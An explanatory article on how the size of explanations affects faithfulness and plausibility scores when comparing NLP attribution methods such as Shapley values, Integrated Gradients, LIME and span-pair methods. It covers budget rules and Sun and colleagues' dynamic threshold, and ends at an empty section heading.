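# Matching explanation sizes when comparing explanation methods

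## What explanation size is and why it affects the scores

An explanation method identifies which parts of an input, or of a model, mattered for a prediction. If a neural network labels a film review negative, the method might return the word "awful", or a number for every word, with the highest number for "awful". Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods, which often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

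Several automatic tests help people choose among explanation methods, but the methods return different amounts of material, and the amount affects the scores. Explanation size is that amount in a stated unit, such as the number of distinct words or the share of the input they make up. A method that returns five words starts with an advantage over a method that returns one on some tests and a disadvantage on others, regardless of which words they return. Matching explanation sizes means having every method return the same amount before comparing scores.

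### Two reading tasks

Many of the experiments use tasks in which a model reads two pieces of text and decides how they relate. In natural language inference, the model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither, in which case the label is neutral. For example, the premise "Two young women are running" and the hypothesis "Two men are walking" have the label contradiction. This pair adds one word to an example from *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* (Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2023).

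SNLI is a large collection of such pairs, and e-SNLI adds human highlights to it. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked evidence, describes the rules for these highlights. Annotators had to mark at least one word in each sentence of a contradictory pair, but for a neutral pair they could mark words only in the hypothesis.

The other task is fact-checking. FEVER pairs a claim with evidence from Wikipedia, and the model decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or is not enough to tell. For 7,071 instances from SNLI and FEVER, Ray Choudhury and colleagues had three annotators link the phrases in one text to the phrases in the other that justified the label. Their dataset, SpanEx, supplies the human explanations for later work on text pairs.

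Input length differs greatly between these datasets. In the ERASER versions, the average document is 16 tokens long in e-SNLI and 327 in FEVER (a token is a word or a piece of one). A five-token explanation therefore covers nearly a third of an average e-SNLI document but less than two per cent of an average FEVER document.

### What the methods return

The most familiar methods give every token a score. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adapts one such score, the Shapley value, from game theory. A token's Shapley value is the change in the prediction when that token is added to the tokens already present, averaged over every order in which the tokens could be added. Suppose a two-word review reads "not good", and a model puts the probability of "negative" at 0.50 with neither word visible, 0.60 with "not" alone, 0.10 with "good" alone and 0.90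 with both. "Not" adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.80 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.45. "Good" subtracts 0.40 if it comes first and adds 0.30 if it comes second, so its value is −0.05. The two values sum to 0.40, which is the rise from 0.50 to 0.90. The number of subsets of tokens doubles with each extra token, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample.

Integrated Gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), computes a score per token differently. It starts from a neutral baseline, which for text can be a vector of zeros in place of each word's numerical representation. It then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, averages the gradient (the output's sensitivity to each input number) along the way, and multiplies that average by the distance travelled. These scores also add up to the difference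 between the predictions for the real input and the baseline. Attention scores take less compute because they reuse the weights the network already uses to mix information between tokens.

LIME hides random subsets of the words in a text and records the complicated model's prediction for each altered copy. It then fits a simple linear model to those predictions, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients serve as the words' scores. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* and limited each text explanation to K words, reasoning that nobody can follow hundreds of weighted features. They kept K constant and left other values to future work.

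Scoring each token separately misses meaning that lies in a combination. In "not good", for example, the word "good" gets a score near zero. Pair methods score combinations of two tokens. *Explanations of Black-Box Models based on Directional Feature Interactions* (Masoomi, Hill et al., 2023) computes the Shapley value of one token using only the subsets that contain another, which replaces a list of d scores with a d × d table. In the review "The movie is the worst; surprisingly awful", the paper found that "surprisingly" had no influence once "worst" was present, while "worst" kept its influence when "surprisingly" was present. Ordinary Shapley values had ranked "surprisingly" among the three most influential words.

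Other methods score pairs of spans, where a span is a run of neighbouring tokens. Ray Choudhury and colleagues link the tokens of the two texts in a network weighted by attention, then run an algorithm that finds densely linked groups. Neighbouring tokens in a group become a span, and each span in one text forms a pair with a span in the other. They score a span pair by summing the weights inside it, which by itself tends to rank longer spans higher. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, use the same algorithm but average the scores instead.

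Some methods select a subset of the input without giving any scores. The best-known design, by Lei and colleagues in 2016, trains one network to pick out words and a second to predict from those words alone. Another method, L2X, looks for the most informative subset of exactly k features. Anchors searches for a subset that almost always preserves the prediction when the rest of the input varies. Such a subset has a fixed size and can't be shortened in a principled way, because its words aren't ranked by importance. The human annotations in SpanEx have the same limitation. A scored list, by contrast, covers the whole input, so its size depends on where somebody decides to cut it.

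Keeping only the first item in each list still leaves explanations of different sizes. That item is one token for a token method, two for a pair method and usually more for a span method. The longer phrases that people marked in SpanEx average about 2.5 to 6.5 tokens, depending on the type of relation, so a pair of them covers roughly 5 to 13 tokens.

### What the tests measure

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model actually used. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on keeping the two separate. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but wrong about the model, the judge is worse off than with one that looks like nonsense. They also imagine a system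 that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system, even though every highlight would misrepresent how the model made its prediction. Human approval is therefore not a substitute for a test of faithfulness.

The usual test intervenes on the input. Write m(x) for the probability that the model gives to its original prediction on input x, and r for the tokens in the explanation. DeYoung and colleagues define two quantities:

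- comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)
- sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Higher comprehensiveness is better, because removing the words that mattered should weaken the prediction. Lower sufficiency is better, because those words alone should be enough to preserve it. Sufficiency is easy to misread, since a "high sufficiency score" sounds good. Both scores can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means the model became more confident without the supposedly important words, which counts against the explanation. Negative sufficiency means the model was more confident with those words alone than with the full text.

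Two other measures appear alongside these. Agreement is the overlap between two explanations of one prediction, or between an explanation and the words that people marked. Overlap with the words people marked measures plausibility. Complexity, usually computed as an entropy, is how evenly an explanation spreads importance over its items. It assumes that a reader grasps one dominant reason more easily than twenty equal ones.

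### One token, two tokens, five tokens

In the example of the runners and walkers, the model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.96 on the full input. This probability and the ones below are invented, but they are not unusual.

| Explanation | Tokens | Probability after removal | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Probability with only these tokens | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
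| Top token: "men" | 1 | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Top token pair: "women" / "men" | 2 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Top span pair: "Two young women" / "Two men" | 5 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| Five minor words: "Two", "young", "are" / "Two", "are" | 5 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.54 |

The span method wins by a wide margin on both measures. But the last row contains the five least important words, which no method would select as an explanation, and it still beats the best single token on both measures. This is because removing any five of the nine tokens badly damages the input, and keeping any five gives the model more information than keeping one.

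Now suppose the token method also returns five tokens: "men", "women", "walking", "running" and "young". Removing them leaves "Two are" and "Two are", and the probability might drop to 0.31, for a comprehensiveness of 0.65. The token method now scores higher than the span method, though only the number of tokens it returns has changed. With other probabilities the span method could still have scored higher, but when both methods return five tokens, the result depends on which words they chose rather than how many. Sun and colleagues match sizes with a dynamic threshold, a token count set separately for each input and applied to all methods.

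Real scores show the same effect. Ray Choudhury and colleagues note that their faithfulness scores correlate positively with the number of tokens changed, and they divide by that number before comparing human explanations with random ones. DeYoung and colleagues ranked the tokens of e-SNLI at random and removed the top-ranked ones, averaging the scores from removing between 1 and 50 per cent of the text. The random ranking still scored 0.081 on comprehensiveness, against 0.105 for attention. When the gap between a method and chance is that narrow, a few extra tokens could easily change the score by more than the gap.

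The problem also affects explanations of large language models. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines a softer test that keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, rather than making a cut. A method whose scores average 0.6 then keeps about six tokens in ten, while one whose scores average 0.3 keeps about three. The first can look more faithful merely because it keeps more of the text. Huang and Chan rescale the scores so that every method keeps the same expected number of tokens.

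Overlap also depends on size, because a longer explanation is more likely to contain the words marked in the other explanation or by the annotator. Entropy depends on size because its maximum rises with the number of items that importance can be spread across.

### Text the model never saw in training

Removing more tokens also does more damage because the remaining text is less like the whole sentences the model was trained on. The model has not learned how to handle a fragment such as "Two are". Sundararajan and colleagues raised this concern about images in 2017. After a tester alters the top pixels, the score may fall only because the network was not trained on images like the altered one. The problem is probably worse for text. *Noiser* (2025) points out that an image usually keeps its meaning under local noise, whereas even a small change to a sentence can make it unlike the model's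 training data.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives an extreme case. Suppose someone trains the language model BERT to judge the sentiment of single words, then explains its predictions by replacing the word with a placeholder for hidden text. Every explanation depends on the model's output for a lone placeholder, which never appeared in the training data. That output depends more on the random starting weights and the training settings than on anything the model learned about words.

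To address this, they added damaged copies of the inputs to the training data. Accuracy on inputs with randomly removed tokens rose by up to 22.9 points, while accuracy on ordinary text fell by 0.7 points. The explanation scores also changed. For a search that tries many random explanations and keeps the best, comprehensiveness fell on every dataset in the main comparison, by 24 points on the question-answering set BoolQ but by less than 3 on SNLI. Sufficiency on SNLI worsened by about 17 points. Part of an ordinary model's good explanation score can therefore come from the model handling damaged inputs badly, and the size of that part depends on the dataset and the measure.

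*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness so that an intervention is valid only if the model was trained on the kind of altered input the test produces. Most comparisons do not meet that standard. Scores also depend on the perturbation operator, the method used to remove tokens, and *ICE* (2026) reports differences of up to 44 percentage points between operators. An equal budget fixes how many tokens are removed but doesn't make the remaining text more natural, so a fair comparison also has to use the same operator throughout.

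## Choosing what to count and how many items to allow

Most comparisons equalise sizes with top-k truncation, which ranks the items by score, keeps the k highest and drops the rest. Researchers must first decide what counts as an item, how to rank the items and how large k should be. Each decision can change which method performs best.

### What to count

Counting distinct tokens instead of items puts single tokens and pairs of spans on the same scale, and it avoids counting a token twice when it appears in two pairs. Tokens still vary in length, because language models split rarer words into pieces, so five tokens may make up only three words. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, score whole words by adding up the attention on their pieces, which probably favours words with many pieces.

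When a budget is set as a share of the input, its size depends on what counts as the input. DeYoung and colleagues get an average of 16 tokens for e-SNLI because they store the premise and hypothesis as separate documents. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) counts the two sentences together and gets about 21. A budget of 20 per cent is therefore three tokens under the first convention and four under the second.

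Some studies also leave part of the input outside the budget. In *The Explanation Game* (2020), Treviso and Martins show the selected words to a simple model, which has to reproduce the prediction of the classifier under study. On SNLI, they select words only from the premise and always show the whole hypothesis. With no premise words, the simple model matches about 74 per cent of the classifier's predictions. Four random premise words raise this to 75.8 per cent, and the four with the most attention raise it to 78.7. On IMDB film reviews, where the simple model sees only the selected words, ten random words give 67.3 per cent and ten chosen by attention give 93.1. The gap between random and attention-chosen words is smaller on SNLI partly because the simple model can match most predictions from the hypothesis alone.

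Larger units can change a comparison too. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) studies language models that decide whether two database records describe the same thing. It compares the models' explanations of their own decisions with explanations from separate methods applied afterwards, scoring both on validity (higher is better). With attributes (whole fields of a record) as the items, the separate methods scored 0.82 to 1 and the self-explanations 0.63 to 0.81. With tokens, the separate methods scored 0.67 to 1, and the self-explanations were comparable, though generally lower.

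Two selections with the same number of tokens can differ in shape, since the tokens may come from anywhere in the text or form one unbroken span. Jain and colleagues' method, FRESH, scores the tokens with one model, selects some of them, and trains a separate classifier on the selected tokens alone. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) applied FRESH to IMDB with lengths fixed in advance. When the tokens could come from anywhere, selecting them by Integrated Gradients gave an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 59.7, against 87.9 for attention scaled by its gradient. With a single span, the scores were 82.5 and 83.2, which reduced the gap from 28.2 points to 0.7. A fair comparison therefore has to fix the shape of the selection as well as its size.

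### How to rank the items

Many methods give negative scores to tokens that count against the prediction. Suppose a model labels a review negative, and a method scores "awful" at 0.40, "charming" at −0.30 and "dull" at 0.20. With k = 2, ranking by signed score keeps "awful" and "dull", while ranking by magnitude keeps "awful" and "charming". If the effects are additive, removing the first pair lowers the probability of "negative" by 0.60, and removing the second lowers it by 0.10. The signed ranking therefore scores higher on comprehensiveness, even though "charming" affected the model more than "dull" did.

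Ranking by magnitude or by signed value gives the same order for attention weights, which are never negative, but the order can differ for methods that produce negative scores. Treviso and Martins rank words by the magnitude of the gradient multiplied by the input, which reached 86.3 per cent on IMDB, well below attention. They suggest that the words with the largest local effect on the output aren't always the most informative. The ranking rule may also be partly responsible, because it can select words that oppose the prediction, and these could mislead the simple model.

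Ties matter most for methods that give many tokens the same score. Sparsemax, a variant of attention, gives many words a weight of zero. On SST, a set of short film review excerpts, Treviso and Martins allowed five words, but sparsemax gave a non-zero weight to only 2.59 words on average. Its top-five version and a version that kept only the non-zero words both scored 85.23 per cent. The scores would match if the zero-weight words never entered the explanation, in which case the "five-word" explanations averaged at most 2.6 words. A program that filled the empty places in text order would instead include more of the review's opening words. Researchers should report the size that each method actually returned as well as the nominal k.

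### How to set the budget

The common rules give very different budgets on short and long texts. The table shows the results for the average document lengths of two ERASER datasets.

| Budget rule | e-SNLI document (16 tokens) | Film review (774 tokens) | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed k, here 5 | 5 | 5 | Every input has about as many important tokens |
| Fixed fraction, here 20% | 3 | 155 | Important tokens grow in proportion to length |
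| Cut-off on the score | Varies | Varies | A given score means the same in every input and method |
| Average length of human highlights | About 4 | About 58 or 148, depending on the annotators' instructions | Models need about as much text as people mark |
| Length set for each input, up to 20% | 1 to 3 | 1 to 155 | The model's reaction to removals shows how much text matters |

A fixed k is the easiest to report and to show to readers. In *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023), Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens list some earlier choices: six features in a study of fraud analysis, one or two tokens in a search for known shortcuts, and eleven in a comparison that set k to a quarter of the average sentence length. Their e-SNLI inputs run from 5 to 113 tokens, so a k of 4 covers 80 per cent of the shortest and under 4 per cent of the longest.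 They also point out that a fixed k can exclude a token that scores almost as high as the last one included, or include tokens with very low scores to fill the remaining places.

A fixed fraction adapts to length, but 155 tokens is a long passage to offer as an explanation. On short texts, rounding is a problem. Twenty per cent of a 12-token sentence is 2.4 tokens, and rounding up to three instead of down to two makes the explanation 50% longer. A fraction can also apply to a whole dataset. Jain and colleagues gave each input a guaranteed minimum, then spent the rest of the budget on the highest-scoring tokens across the dataset. They concluded that pooling the budget made no significant difference. Their table supports this for scattered tokens, but pooled single spans did significantly worse in five of ten comparisons, by up to 4.3 points of F1.

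Pooling and score cut-offs both require scores that are comparable across inputs. Kamp and colleagues note that scores tend to shrink as sentences get longer. Attention weights, for example, sum to 1, so the average weight is 0.125 in an 8-token sentence and 0.05 in a 20-token one. If a model spreads its attention evenly, a cut-off of 0.1 keeps every token in the short sentence and none in the long one. Different methods also score on different scales, so a shared cut-off doesn't make their explanations the same size.

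*Can I Trust the Explainer?* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2019) applied a cut-off of 0.1 to the model's predictions, not to the explanation scores, as Kamp and colleagues report. The model rated beers from 0 to 1, and Camburu and colleagues called a token clearly relevant if removing it alone moved the rating by at least 0.1, one step on the scale that reviewers used. This threshold means the same thing in short and long reviews. Usually only one or two tokens per review passed it, and it can miss words that matter only in combination. Camburu and colleagues used it to find tokens that any good ranking should place above irrelevant ones, not to decide how long an explanation should be.

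### Borrowing the length from people

DeYoung and colleagues set the budget for each dataset at k_d, the average length of the human highlights in dataset d. Comprehensiveness then measures how much the prediction changes when as many tokens are removed as people typically mark. Jain and colleagues round the human average to the nearest ten per cent of the text. Where no highlights exist, as with SST and AG News (a set of news articles), they use 20 per cent as a convention.

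The average length of human highlights depends on what annotators were asked to do. In ERASER's validation data, highlights cover 7.45 per cent of the film reviews under the original instructions, but 19.10 per cent of the reviews where annotators marked all the evidence, which is 58 versus 148 tokens for an average review. Jain and colleagues set the budget at 30 per cent for their film review data, where highlights cover 9 per cent of the training text and 31 per cent of the test text. In FEVER and in MultiRC, a reading comprehension dataset, annotators marked whole sentences, so the budget includes all the minor words in those sentences. A method that selects individual tokens can fill those places with words from anywhere in the text.

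A single average also hides differences between labels. Carton and colleagues found that highlights in e-SNLI cover close to 40 per cent of the text for entailment but 16 per cent for neutral, or roughly eight tokens against three, so the average of five tokens fits neither label. The difference is larger in their example of Wikipedia comments, where annotators highlighted personal attacks. The highlights covered 35 per cent of the text in comments labelled as attacks and under 5 per cent in the others. The evidence that a comment contains no attack is that there is nothing to highlight, but a fixed budget forces a method to highlight something.

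The model may also use a different amount of text from the amount people mark. Camburu and colleagues studied Lei and colleagues' word-selecting model, whose selected words they could count. In the reviews they kept for their test, the model selected about 17, 11 and 9 tokens on average for the beers' appearance, aroma and palate, while human annotators had highlighted 23, 18 and 13. L2X has to know k, the number of tokens to select, in advance, so Camburu and colleagues gave it the human averages. In about 30 per cent of reviews, L2X ranked at least one irrelevant token above a clearly relevant one, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for SHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values. Camburu and colleagues suspect that fixing k in advance is a major limitation of L2X.

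### Setting a length for each input

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, choose the length by testing the model. For one input and one explanation method, their procedure is:

1. Score all the tokens.
2. Remove the top token, then the top two, and so on up to a limit N.
3. After each removal, measure how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those for the full text.
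4. Keep the length at which they moved furthest.

The limit N is the fixed length that Jain and colleagues used, so the new explanations can never be longer than the fixed-length ones they are compared with. On long texts, trying a new length at every 2 per cent of the input instead of every token made the search about seven times faster, with little loss of faithfulness.

On SST and AG News, the average explanation length fell from 20 to about 16 per cent of the text, a drop of only about one token on such short texts. On MultiRC it fell from 20 to about 15 per cent, a drop of about 15 tokens. LIME's explanations shrank the most there, by more than 6 per cent of the text, or about 20 tokens. Comprehensiveness rose by 10 to 20 per cent on MultiRC despite the shorter explanations, but held steady or fell on SST. Sufficiency, rescaled so that higher is better, usually got slightly worse, as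 expected when the model sees less text.

The gain in comprehensiveness is weaker evidence than it looks, because the procedure chooses the length that changes the output most, and comprehensiveness measures nearly the same change. The chosen lengths also depend heavily on the limit, N. When Chrysostomou and Aletras doubled N, the average length for scattered tokens rose from 15.0 to 29.3 per cent on MultiRC and from 15.8 to 33.2 per cent on AG News. If the procedure were finding the amount of text the model needed, raising the limit should have changed the lengths much less.

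Choosing the method for each input helped more than choosing the length. With scattered tokens on MultiRC, the best fixed method at a fixed length scored 0.42 on comprehensiveness. Varying only the length raised this to 0.46, varying only the method raised it to 0.59, and varying both raised it to 0.62.

Methods under the same limit can still produce explanations of different sizes. On MultiRC, LIME's explanations covered 13.4 per cent of the text and attention's covered 15.9 per cent. Sun and colleagues' dynamic threshold avoids this by using the same count for every method, while Kamp and colleagues' dynamic k sets each method's count from the peaks in its own scores.

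### Methods with no size setting

Trained selectors are harder to match. In the design by Lei and colleagues, training penalises the selector for each word it picks. The researcher sets the strength of the penalty but learns the resulting length only after training. Jain and colleagues ran 20 searches for good settings on each of several datasets, and many ended with a selector that picked the whole document or nothing.

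DeYoung and colleagues suggested that one of their own results might come from differences in how much text each system could select. Lei and colleagues' selector, which could select any words, led to better final predictions than a two-stage system built from BERT models, which could select only whole sentences. On film reviews, the scores were 0.914 and 0.860. This comparison was about how well the systems did the task, but differences in the amount of text selected would also affect a comparison of faithfulness.

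One solution is to retrain the selector at a target length. Jain and colleagues changed the penalty to max(0, s − d), where s is the selected share of the text and d is the target, so the penalty is zero until the share passes d. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, used a selector whose expected share can be calculated exactly during training. The penalty gets stronger while that share is above the target and weaker while it is below. On beer reviews, the selector picked exactly the target share of 13 or 7 per cent. When they tried the same technique on Lei and colleagues' selector, training became unstable, and the selector sometimes picked every word. Retraining also produces a new selector and a new predictor for each length, so the scores at 10 and 20 per cent come from different models.

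Truncating explanations to the required length takes less compute. Jain and colleagues did this to the selectors' output at test time. On SST, FRESH reached an F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for Lei and colleagues' selector and 0.60 for Bastings and colleagues' selector. However, FRESH's classifier had trained on extracts of the tested length, while a truncated selector's predictor may have trained on longer ones. This mismatch could explain part of FRESH's lead. Truncation also can't lengthen an explanation that is too short.

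It is usually fairer to keep the selector's output as it is and cut the other method's explanation to the same size, provided that method ranks its tokens. Bastings and colleagues did this for beer reviews, cutting attention to the top 13 or 7 per cent of words. For palate, at 7 per cent, 65.3 per cent of the words chosen by attention fell within the human highlights, compared with 80.2 per cent for Lei and colleagues' selector and 89.8 per cent for their own. This matches only the average sizes, because a selector can take a larger share of some reviews than of others, while attention takes the same share of each. Cutting the ranked list to the number of words the selector chose in each review would remove that advantage.

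Researchers can also run each method at several of its natural lengths and plot the score against the size. Bastings and colleagues did this for SST with five sentiment labels. Their selector was more accurate than Lei and colleagues' at every share of the text they plotted. At about 40 per cent of the text, it scored 45.8 on the test set, against 42.2 for Lei and colleagues' selector and 47.4 for a model that read everything. On beer reviews, the two selectors' errors became more similar as they selected more text, so a comparison at a single large size would have hidden most of the difference. If two curves cross, the better method depends on the size, and researchers who want a single number have to average over sizes.

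### Whether to force one size at all

The main objection to using the same size for every explanation is that some explanations need more words. Chrysostomou and Aletras give the example "It's just incredibly dull." A limit of 20 per cent of the text allowed only "incredibly", while a limit of 40 per cent let their procedure return "incredibly dull".

Methods can also need different numbers of items because they answer different questions. Camburu and colleagues imagine a model that gives a review 0.9 if it contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", and otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good". For "The movie was good, it was actually nice", a method that looks for the smallest sufficient set should return only "nice". Shapley values give 0.4 to "nice" and 0.3 to "good", because "good" would have mattered if "nice" had been absent. Both explanations are correct. Requiring two words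 from each method would make the first add an unnecessary word, and requiring one would make the second leave out "good".

Matching the number of words doesn't always make a comparison fair. For "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", the smallest sufficient set is "very" and "good", but the two highest Shapley values belong to "good" and "nice". Both explanations have two words, but a sufficiency test favours the method designed to find a sufficient set.

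These are good reasons to let sizes vary, but a method that chooses its own size must report that size, and the comparison must account for it. Otherwise, a selector that returns the whole document gets a perfect sufficiency score. Treviso and Martins list the average number of words beside their results. On Yelp reviews, they tested 1.5-entmax, a sparse form of attention, with the same classifier throughout. The ten highest-weighted words let the simple model match 82.2 per cent of the predictions. Keeping every word with a non-zero weight took 61 words on average and matched 81.4 per cent. With sparsemax, going from ten words to an average of 24 raised the score from 82.5 to 83.6 per cent. Whether that gain is worth 14 more words depends on who will read the explanation, and judging it requires both the score and the size.

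## Equal token counts for single tokens, token pairs and span pairs

Cutting every ranked list at the same k doesn't make explanations the same size when some methods return single tokens and others return pairs of tokens or spans. Researchers had mostly avoided this problem by comparing token methods with other token methods and span methods with other span methods. Sun and colleagues wanted to compare all three types on the same inputs, so they measured size in distinct tokens. For each input, they count the tokens in the span pairs, then extend the other two lists until they cover the same number.

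### How the dynamic threshold works

Take an input x that consists of two texts, and a method that ranks its items by score. Write T(x, k) for the set of distinct tokens in the top k items. A token that appears in two items counts once. A word that occurs in both texts counts as two tokens, because it fills two positions. The procedure has three steps:

1. Count the distinct tokens in the top k span pairs: θ(x, k) = |T_span(x, k)|.
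2. Lengthen the token list to k_token items, so that |T_token(x, k_token)| = θ(x, k).
3. Lengthen the list of token pairs to k_pair items, so that |T_pair(x, k_pair)| = θ(x, k).

The number θ is the dynamic threshold. Each single token adds one to the count, so k_token always equals θ. Token pairs are harder to match because a new pair can add two, one or no tokens.

One of Sun and colleagues' examples from SNLI has the premise "A man playing guitar on stage", the hypothesis "A man playing banjo on the floor" and the label contradiction. In this illustration, each word counts as one token and both rankings are invented. A span method ranks three span pairs as in the table, and a pair method ranks its token pairs in this order: guitar/banjo, stage/banjo, stage/floor, guitar/floor, playing/playing, on/the.

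| k | Span pair added | θ | Single tokens needed | Token pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "playing guitar" / "playing banjo" | 4 | 4 | 3 or 4 |
| 2 | "stage" / "playing banjo" | 5 | 5 | No exact match: 4 pairs cover 4 tokens, 5 pairs cover 6 |
| 3 | "on" / "the floor" | 8 | 8 | 6 |

The top two span pairs share the phrase "playing banjo". Their lengths add up to seven tokens, but they contain only five distinct ones. Overlap like this is probably common in the real data. Sun and colleagues report an entropy of 2.62 as the upper limit for their complexity scores on SNLI with BERT, which is the entropy of about 14 equally weighted items. A typical input therefore has about 14 span pairs. Without overlap, 14 span pairs would contain at least 28 tokens, but the average SNLI input has about 21.

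Because pairs can overlap, different numbers of pairs can also cover the same number of tokens. In the example, the first three pairs cover four tokens, and the fourth pair, guitar/floor, adds none because both words already appear in earlier pairs. Using three or four pairs makes no difference to a test that masks all the tokens at once, but it does affect an average over successive steps.

A budget of five tokens can't be matched exactly, because the fifth pair raises the count from four to six. Sun and colleagues don't explain what they do in this case. Stopping at four tokens puts the pair method at a disadvantage, and going on to six gives it an advantage on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Using only one token from the fifth pair would match the count, but the item would no longer be a pair. A reasonable compromise is to score the list at four tokens and at six, then average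 the two scores. The overshoot is at most one token, since no pair adds more than two. That is a fifth of a budget of five, but it matters little in a budget of 30.

### The experiment

Sun and colleagues used SNLI and FEVER because these were the only datasets in which people had annotated links between the two texts. They trained BERT-base (12 encoder layers) and BART-base (six encoder and six decoder layers) on each dataset. The four models had F1 scores between 84.9 and 89.5 on the test sets. Because Shapley values take a lot of computation, they sampled 4,000 inputs from each training, development and test set and left out larger decoder-only models, the kind behind today's chatbots.

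They computed each type of explanation with three techniques:

| Technique | Score for a single token | Score for a token pair |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley | The token's estimated Shapley value | The average of two values: each token's Shapley value when the other is present |
| Attention | The attention weight between the token and the first token of the input | The average attention weight between the two tokens |
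| Integrated Gradients | The token's Integrated Gradients score | A similar calculation applied to the attention links between the two tokens, combined across layers |

Each token pair contains one token from each text. To get span pairs, the researchers ran the grouping algorithm from Ray Choudhury and colleagues on each explanation method's token-pair scores.

The way the researchers score span pairs affects the budget. They describe a span pair's score as the average of the token-pair scores inside it, but their printed formula divides the sum of those scores by the number of tokens in the two spans, not by the number of token pairs. If every token pair scores 0.2, a true average gives every span pair 0.2, whatever its length. The formula gives 0.1 to a pair of one-token spans, 0.2 to a pair of two-token spans and 0.3 to a pair of three-token spans. If the researchers' program follows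 the formula, longer spans move up the ranking and increase the budget for all three types.

In the faithfulness tests, the number of tokens in the top three span pairs determines how many tokens are used for single tokens and token pairs. Both tests replace tokens with a placeholder instead of deleting them, and record whether the predicted label changes.

Counting label changes is a coarser measure than the fall in probability, which DeYoung and colleagues use. If masking lowers the probability of "contradiction" from 0.96 to 0.52, the label stays the same and the score is zero, but a fall from 0.51 to 0.48 can change the label and give a score of one. The model also has to label texts that consist mostly of placeholders. If it usually labels them "neutral", almost any explanation will pass the sufficiency test and fail the comprehensiveness test on inputs that the model originally called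 neutral, so those inputs add little to the comparison.

The definition of sufficiency is also inconsistent. The equation gives a score of 1 when the label stays the same, so higher would be better. But the text introducing the equation defines sufficiency by the number of label changes, the appendix averages label changes, and the figure captions mark lower scores as better. The equation is probably a mistake. Interpreting the plotted scores by the equation would reverse the ranking, so the ranking Sun and colleagues give in words is the better guide.

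### Which type was most faithful

Two datasets, two models and three techniques make 12 cases. In each case, the three types compete on both measures.

| Type | Most comprehensive | Comprehensiveness against random tokens | Most sufficient | Sufficiency against random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | 7 of 12 | Always better | 3 of 12 | Always better |
| Token pairs | 5 of 12 | Mostly worse with Integrated Gradients | 2 of 12 | Struggle to do better on FEVER |
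| Span pairs | 0 of 12 | Always better | 7 of 12 | Struggle to do better on FEVER |

The random selections match the average θ across the dataset rather than each input's own θ. Only single tokens consistently beat the random selections on both measures. Sun and colleagues attribute the weak sufficiency on FEVER to its longer texts. Three span pairs cover a smaller share of a long text, so the model's input is mostly placeholders, and the few visible tokens may have little influence on the label.

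Sun and colleagues attribute the span results to the extra words that make a span coherent. These words often contribute nothing to the prediction, so masking them uses up the token budget without changing the label. But when the explanation is the model's only input, a phrase such as "playing guitar" may be more informative than two unconnected words.

The researchers didn't test this explanation separately, and other evidence for it is mixed. In the earlier IMDB experiment with FRESH, requiring a single unbroken span helped Integrated Gradients a lot but slightly hurt attention scaled by its gradient. Coherence may help most when a method is poor at choosing individual words.

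Twelve cases is also a small sample. If the three types were equally good and chance decided each case independently, some type would still win seven or more of the 12 cases about 20 per cent of the time, but some type would win none only about 2 per cent of the time. The evidence that span pairs are less comprehensive is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are more sufficient. Both results are weaker than these percentages suggest, because the 12 cases come from only four trained models, and some of each model's quirks probably affect all three techniques. Counting wins also ignores the size of the margins.

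The best technique varied too. Among the single-token explanations, attention was the most comprehensive for BERT and Shapley was for BART. Across all three explanation types, attention and Shapley were generally more comprehensive than Integrated Gradients. No technique was consistently best on sufficiency.

The comparison between techniques may not be matched for size. The equation for θ refers to "the" span method, but there are three span methods, and they can return spans of different lengths. If each technique's own span pairs set its budget, comparing Shapley tokens with Shapley spans is fair, but comparing Shapley tokens with Integrated Gradients tokens may not be, because one list could be longer. Smaller budgets could then explain part of the apparent weakness of Integrated Gradients. Reporting the average θ for each technique would show whether the budgets differ.

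### Matching the endpoint or the whole path

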